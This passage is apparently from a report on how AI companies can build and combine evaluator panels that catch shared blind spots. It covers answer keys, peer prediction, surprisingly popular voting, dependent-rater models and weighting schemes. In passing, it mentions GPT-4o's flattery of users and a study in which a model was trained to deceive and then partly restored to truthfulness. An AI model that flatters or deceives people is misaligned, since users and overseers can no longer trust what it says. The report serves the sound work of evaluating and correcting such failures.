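The best protection is an answer key that doesn't depend on the staff's opinion. A computer can check arithmetic and whether code works. Other items could come from failures that users found after a model's release, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, or from published research that its authors later corrected. The company could also pay outsiders from several professions to plant errors. People interviewed by Harvey and colleagues warned that an unrepresentative answer key will keep missing certain problems, so items from only one of these sources would not be enough.

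### What can a company do without known answers?

For some questions, such as whether a new model will be safe to release, nobody can establish the answer in advance. Methods for these questions rely on an assumption instead of an answer key, and that assumption often fails when a panel shares a blind spot.

#### A second panel

A company can recruit a second panel in a different way, give it the same items and investigate wherever the two panels disagree. This assumes that both panels are looking for the same thing, unlike the experts and crowdworkers whose ratings of summaries were consistent within each group but unrelated between the groups. It also assumes that the second panel doesn't have the same blind spot as the first.

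The overlap between two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. If two reviewers find 70 flaws each, and 60 of these are the same, the estimated total is 70 × 70 / 60, or about 82. Together they have found 80 different flaws, so only about two seem to be left.

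The estimate is too low if the same flaws are hard for both reviewers to find. If there were 100 flaws and a fifth were much harder to find than the rest, as in the earlier example, two reviewers would produce almost exactly these figures, but nearly 20 flaws would be left instead of two. A low estimate therefore doesn't show that few flaws remain, though a high one is still a useful warning.

#### Peer prediction

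Peer prediction scores people by how well their answers help predict other people's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models. A separate, often much weaker model estimated how likely one AI was to give its answer, both with and without seeing a second AI's answer. The second AI scored higher the more its answer raised this estimate. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive.

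The method is designed to reward honesty, but it can also give a high score to an honest mistake that everyone makes, because nine evaluators who sincerely believe the same wrong answer predict each other's answers very well. Qiu and colleagues' proof that the method rewards honesty also requires either that all participants start with the same expectations or that they form a large pool representing a varied population. A small panel hired through one essay lacks the size and variety that the second condition requires.

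Peer prediction can also reward agreement on superficial cues. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who mark each other's essays. Every student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammar at a glance, so marking on those cues may produce more agreement than reading carefully. The paper proves that no scheme based only on the students' reports can guarantee that careful, honest marking earns the highest reward.

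Gao and colleagues recommend having a trusted marker check a random sample. Students earn more for agreeing with the trusted mark when there is one, and receive a fixed reward otherwise. In their analysis, this needed fewer trusted marks than combining the checks with peer prediction. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that their theorem assumes much of its conclusion, but accepts that cues that take little effort to find are common in practice, so the criticism of peer prediction may be strong. For a company, following the recommendation would mean using known-answer items again, but only for a sample of the work.

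A company can partly correct for a cue it suspects. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, wanted to catch workers who copy their labels from a chatbot. They obtained the chatbot's labels and compared workers only within groups of questions that it had labelled the same way. Workers gained points for matching another worker's answer to the same question and lost points for matching another worker's answer to a different one, so those who only copied scored about zero.

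On two sets of real labels, the assumption needed to catch simple copying or guessing held when the researchers and the cheats used the same chatbot. The stronger assumptions needed to catch every kind of cheating usually failed. A company might try the same method, replacing the chatbot's labels with an answer's length or number of sources. It would then credit evaluators only for agreement that the suspected cue doesn't explain, but it wouldn't reveal a cue no one had thought of.

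#### Asking people to predict the majority

Sometimes a few people know the answer and know that most people will get it wrong. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city.

Drazen Prelec and his colleagues proposed asking people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 65 per cent of a group say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. They expect 90 per cent of the group to say yes, while those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect 80 per cent to. The average prediction is about 87 per cent, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and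 the method chooses "no", which is correct even though most people said yes.

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) develops this into a model that assumes people use what they know to make sensible predictions about each other. The model performed well against several others on data from seven studies, on subjects ranging from art prices to skin lesions.

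This looks like the most useful method for evaluators among those that need no answer key, because it can pick a minority's answer and takes each person only a few seconds. But it works only if someone on the panel has noticed the flaw. Evaluators hired through the same filter might also expect their colleagues to agree with them, which would make the minority's predictions less useful.

#### Models of dependent raters

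Statisticians can estimate each rater's accuracy from the pattern of everyone's verdicts. The best-known method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, assumes that raters err independently given the true answer. A shared blind spot breaks that assumption. When Kohli tried the method on nine AI judges, it was right 70.7 per cent of the time, while a simple majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time.

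Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare several imperfect diagnostic tests. They have developed models that let the tests' errors depend on each other, including the two kinds in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025). But they have to choose the form of dependence. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites a finding by Paul Albert and Lori Dodd that models with different forms of dependence can fit the same data equally well and still give different estimates of accuracy. A company would therefore still need some known answers to choose between the models.

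### Comparing the remedies

Once a company knows which mistakes its evaluators share, it can change who is on the panel or how it combines their verdicts. Some of these remedies cost much more than others, and most of the evidence for them comes from work on forecasting or AI judges.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Select on tested accuracy | Strong for forecasters | Writing and replacing test items |
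| Add people who catch what others miss | Good for forecasters, mixed for AI judges | Testing candidates and the panel on the same items |
| Collect verdicts before discussion | Mixed on whether discussion helps | Almost none |
| Mix recruitment routes | Indirect | More recruitment, and tests to see if the routes differ |
| Select randomly from the public | Good for judging news headlines | Many people, few with specialist knowledge |
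| Jury learning | Changes verdicts, but not shown to make them more accurate | Ratings from many identifiable people |
| Weight people by contribution | Good for forecasters | A long record for each person |
| Weight people by Cooke's method | Disputed | Test questions that people answer with numerical ranges |

#### Choosing the members

Selecting judges by their tested accuracy is the best place to start, since forecasters' past accuracy predicted their later accuracy better than their writing did. But the most accurate judges may share most of their remaining mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading AI models from different companies, each of which was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

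The same paper tested what happens when weaker judges join a strong panel. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on a set of general questions and from 2.0 to 3.1 on a set of safety questions. The table shows how often the majority verdict was right:

| Panel | General questions | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models from different companies | 93.3% | 68.0% |
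| Six leading models | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 91.5% | 71.3% |

On the general questions, where the leading models were much more accurate than the small ones, the best three did better on their own than the mixed panel. On the safety questions, the leading models' advantage was much smaller, and the mixed panel did better. This fits Hogarth's formula, since variety helps more when it requires giving up less accuracy.

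To add useful variety to a panel, a company can check how many of the panel's shared mistakes each candidate avoids. Suppose the panel misses 40 planted flaws. One candidate is right on 85 per cent of all the items but catches only 2 of the 40, while another is right on 75 per cent and catches 12. For red-teaming, the second candidate is the better addition. The company should confirm the choice on new items, because when many candidates are compared, the top result is probably due partly to luck.

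Removing a judge can also improve a panel. Kohli found that for six of the nine AI judges, removing that judge alone made the majority verdict more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were closely correlated with those of two other judges, raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

Mixing recruitment routes is a sensible way to find people who make different mistakes, but evaluators from different sources can still make the same ones. When Kohli kept only the best AI judge from each of seven companies, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Likewise, a company that recruits through universities, a professional association and a patients' group should test whether the three groups miss different things before paying to keep all three routes.

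Choosing evaluators at random from the public avoids an employer's filter. It suits tasks that need no special knowledge, such as noticing that an answer is confusing. When laypeople rated news headlines, the average of about 20 ratings came close to professional fact-checkers' ratings. Some selection remains, because people can decline, and those who accept may be more confident or have more free time. A company can correct for differences in age or education, but not easily for traits it hasn't measured.

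#### Collecting verdicts before discussion

Recording everyone's verdict before a discussion takes almost no effort and preserves evidence that the discussion could erase. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students estimate facts such as crime figures. Seeing each other's estimates made the students' answers more alike without making the group more accurate.

But discussion can also correct mistakes, as it did when people explained the answers to reasoning problems. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment in which 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires answered general knowledge questions alone and then in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. A company can get both benefits by recording the panel's verdicts before and after discussion. Checking both sets on items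 with known answers would show whether its own evaluators correct each other or just follow the most persuasive member.

#### Weighting the verdicts

Contribution weighting gives more influence to people who improve the group's average, and it worked well for Budescu and Chen's forecasters. Weighting has done less for AI judges. When Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy, the panel was right 72.2 per cent of the time instead of 72.0. Weights based on the correlations between judges' errors helped on one set of questions but did worse than a simple majority on another.

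Hossain and colleagues used 100 known answers at a time to choose between four ways of counting votes or ranking verdicts by reliability. On eight new datasets, they ended up with a plain majority vote every time. A company should therefore give every evaluator an equal vote unless it has enough known answers to show that another method does better.

Roger Cooke's method, called the Classical Model, is for experts who estimate quantities, such as how many people a failure would harm. Harkema (2022), in *Is every expert equal?*, explains how it works:

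1. Experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each one, they usually give a best guess and a range that they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the answer.
2. A calibration score compares how often the answers fall inside and outside the ranges with how often they should.
3. An information score rewards narrow ranges, so that no one can do well just by giving very wide ones.
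4. The two scores are multiplied together, and each expert's weight is their share of the total.

The method gives overconfident experts much less influence. With 20 test questions, an expert whose ranges miss 2 answers, one on each side, can get a perfect calibration score of 1. An expert whose ranges miss 8, four on each side, gets about 0.006. If their ranges are equally informative, the first expert has more than 150 times as much influence as the second.

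Critics doubt that the test questions justify such large differences. Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that performance weights looked better than they were because supporters judged them on the same questions used to set them. On questions left out of the weighting, their advantage over equal weights was much less clear. Cooke replied that Clemen's way of leaving questions out was biased against the method, and performance weights did better than equal weights in later tests by Cooke and colleagues.

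Harkema used 50 studies that had applied the method to test whether the experts really differed in skill. He shuffled the experts' answers within each study to create 1,000 imaginary panels, then compared the best real expert with the best imaginary ones. Across all the studies, chance alone did not explain the differences between experts, but he could not rule it out for the health studies or the policy studies on their own. Harkema suggests that the method may work mainly by reducing the influence of the worst experts. Cooke was on Harkema's thesis committee, so these doubts don't come from an opponent of the method.

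A more basic limitation for finding shared blind spots is that the method scores each expert separately. Two experts who do well on the test but always make the same mistakes both get high weights.

#### Jury learning

Mitchell Gordon and colleagues at Stanford proposed jury learning in 2022. They trained a model to predict how each of many people would rate a comment. A developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example half women and half men, and the model predicts how jurors who fit that description would vote. In a test, the juries that practitioners chose changed about 14 per cent of the verdicts on whether comments were toxic.

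A predicted jury makes the choice of whose views count explicit, which is valuable when people disagree about values. It is less promising for catching factual errors, because the model learns jurors' mistakes along with their opinions and will overlook whatever the real people would have overlooked. In later tests, knowing a new rater's demographics barely improved predictions of their ratings, so a jury chosen by demographics may not represent those groups very well.

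### Where specialist knowledge has to stay

A varied panel still needs people who can recognise the flaws. If a chatbot recommends two drugs that are dangerous together, nine people without medical knowledge may all approve the answer, whatever their backgrounds. Panellists should still need specialist knowledge wherever a layperson couldn't find the error with a quick search and couldn't tell whether a colleague's objection was correct. Assessing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon also clearly requires specialists, and a company has good reason not to show such material to randomly chosen members of the public.

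Panel members should be required to have the relevant knowledge, however they acquired it. Pharmacists, nurses and doctors all learn about dangerous combinations of drugs, but they see different patients and different mistakes. A company could give them all the same test on drug safety, then choose panel members from each profession among those who pass. The test would let in fewer unqualified people than an essay would, without limiting the panel to people with one kind of training.

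### How a mixed panel can fail

Low correlation may only mean that some evaluators are careless. Suppose the errors of nine evaluators who judge answers as right or wrong have a correlation of 0.47, which makes their effective number about 1.9. Replacing four of them with coin tosses raises the effective number to about 4.4, because coin tosses aren't correlated with anything. The panel now has less information, but by this measure it looks more than twice as good. A company should never use the effective number without also checking accuracy.

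A mixed panel can also outvote the member chosen for being different. Checking every answer that receives even one objection would solve this, but it would also mean checking many good answers. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are good, and each of nine evaluators independently objects to 5 per cent of good answers by mistake. About 350 good answers would then receive at least one objection.

Requiring two objections reduces the number of good answers to check to about 70, but it misses every flaw that only one member can see. It may be better to check a single objection when the member who raised it has caught similar planted flaws before, and to require two objections otherwise. Members' results on known-answer items would show who has caught such flaws, so the company wouldn't have to guess from their CVs.

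### Scoring written reasons

If the company scores evaluators' explanations of their verdicts to tell knowledgeable dissenters from careless ones, it will again select for articulateness, this time among people it has already hired. Forecasters who rated each other's explanations favoured longer ones regardless of accuracy, so using such scores to decide whose verdicts count would probably give the most influence to the people who write the most, even on a panel recruited to avoid that.

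The company needs the explanation only to find and check the flaw. It could ask which sentence is wrong, what is wrong with it and where someone could confirm this, and accept rough notes or a voice recording. It could then give credit based on whether the flaw turned out to be real. "Para 2, dose is for adults, see leaflet" would get as much credit as a well-written page making the same point.
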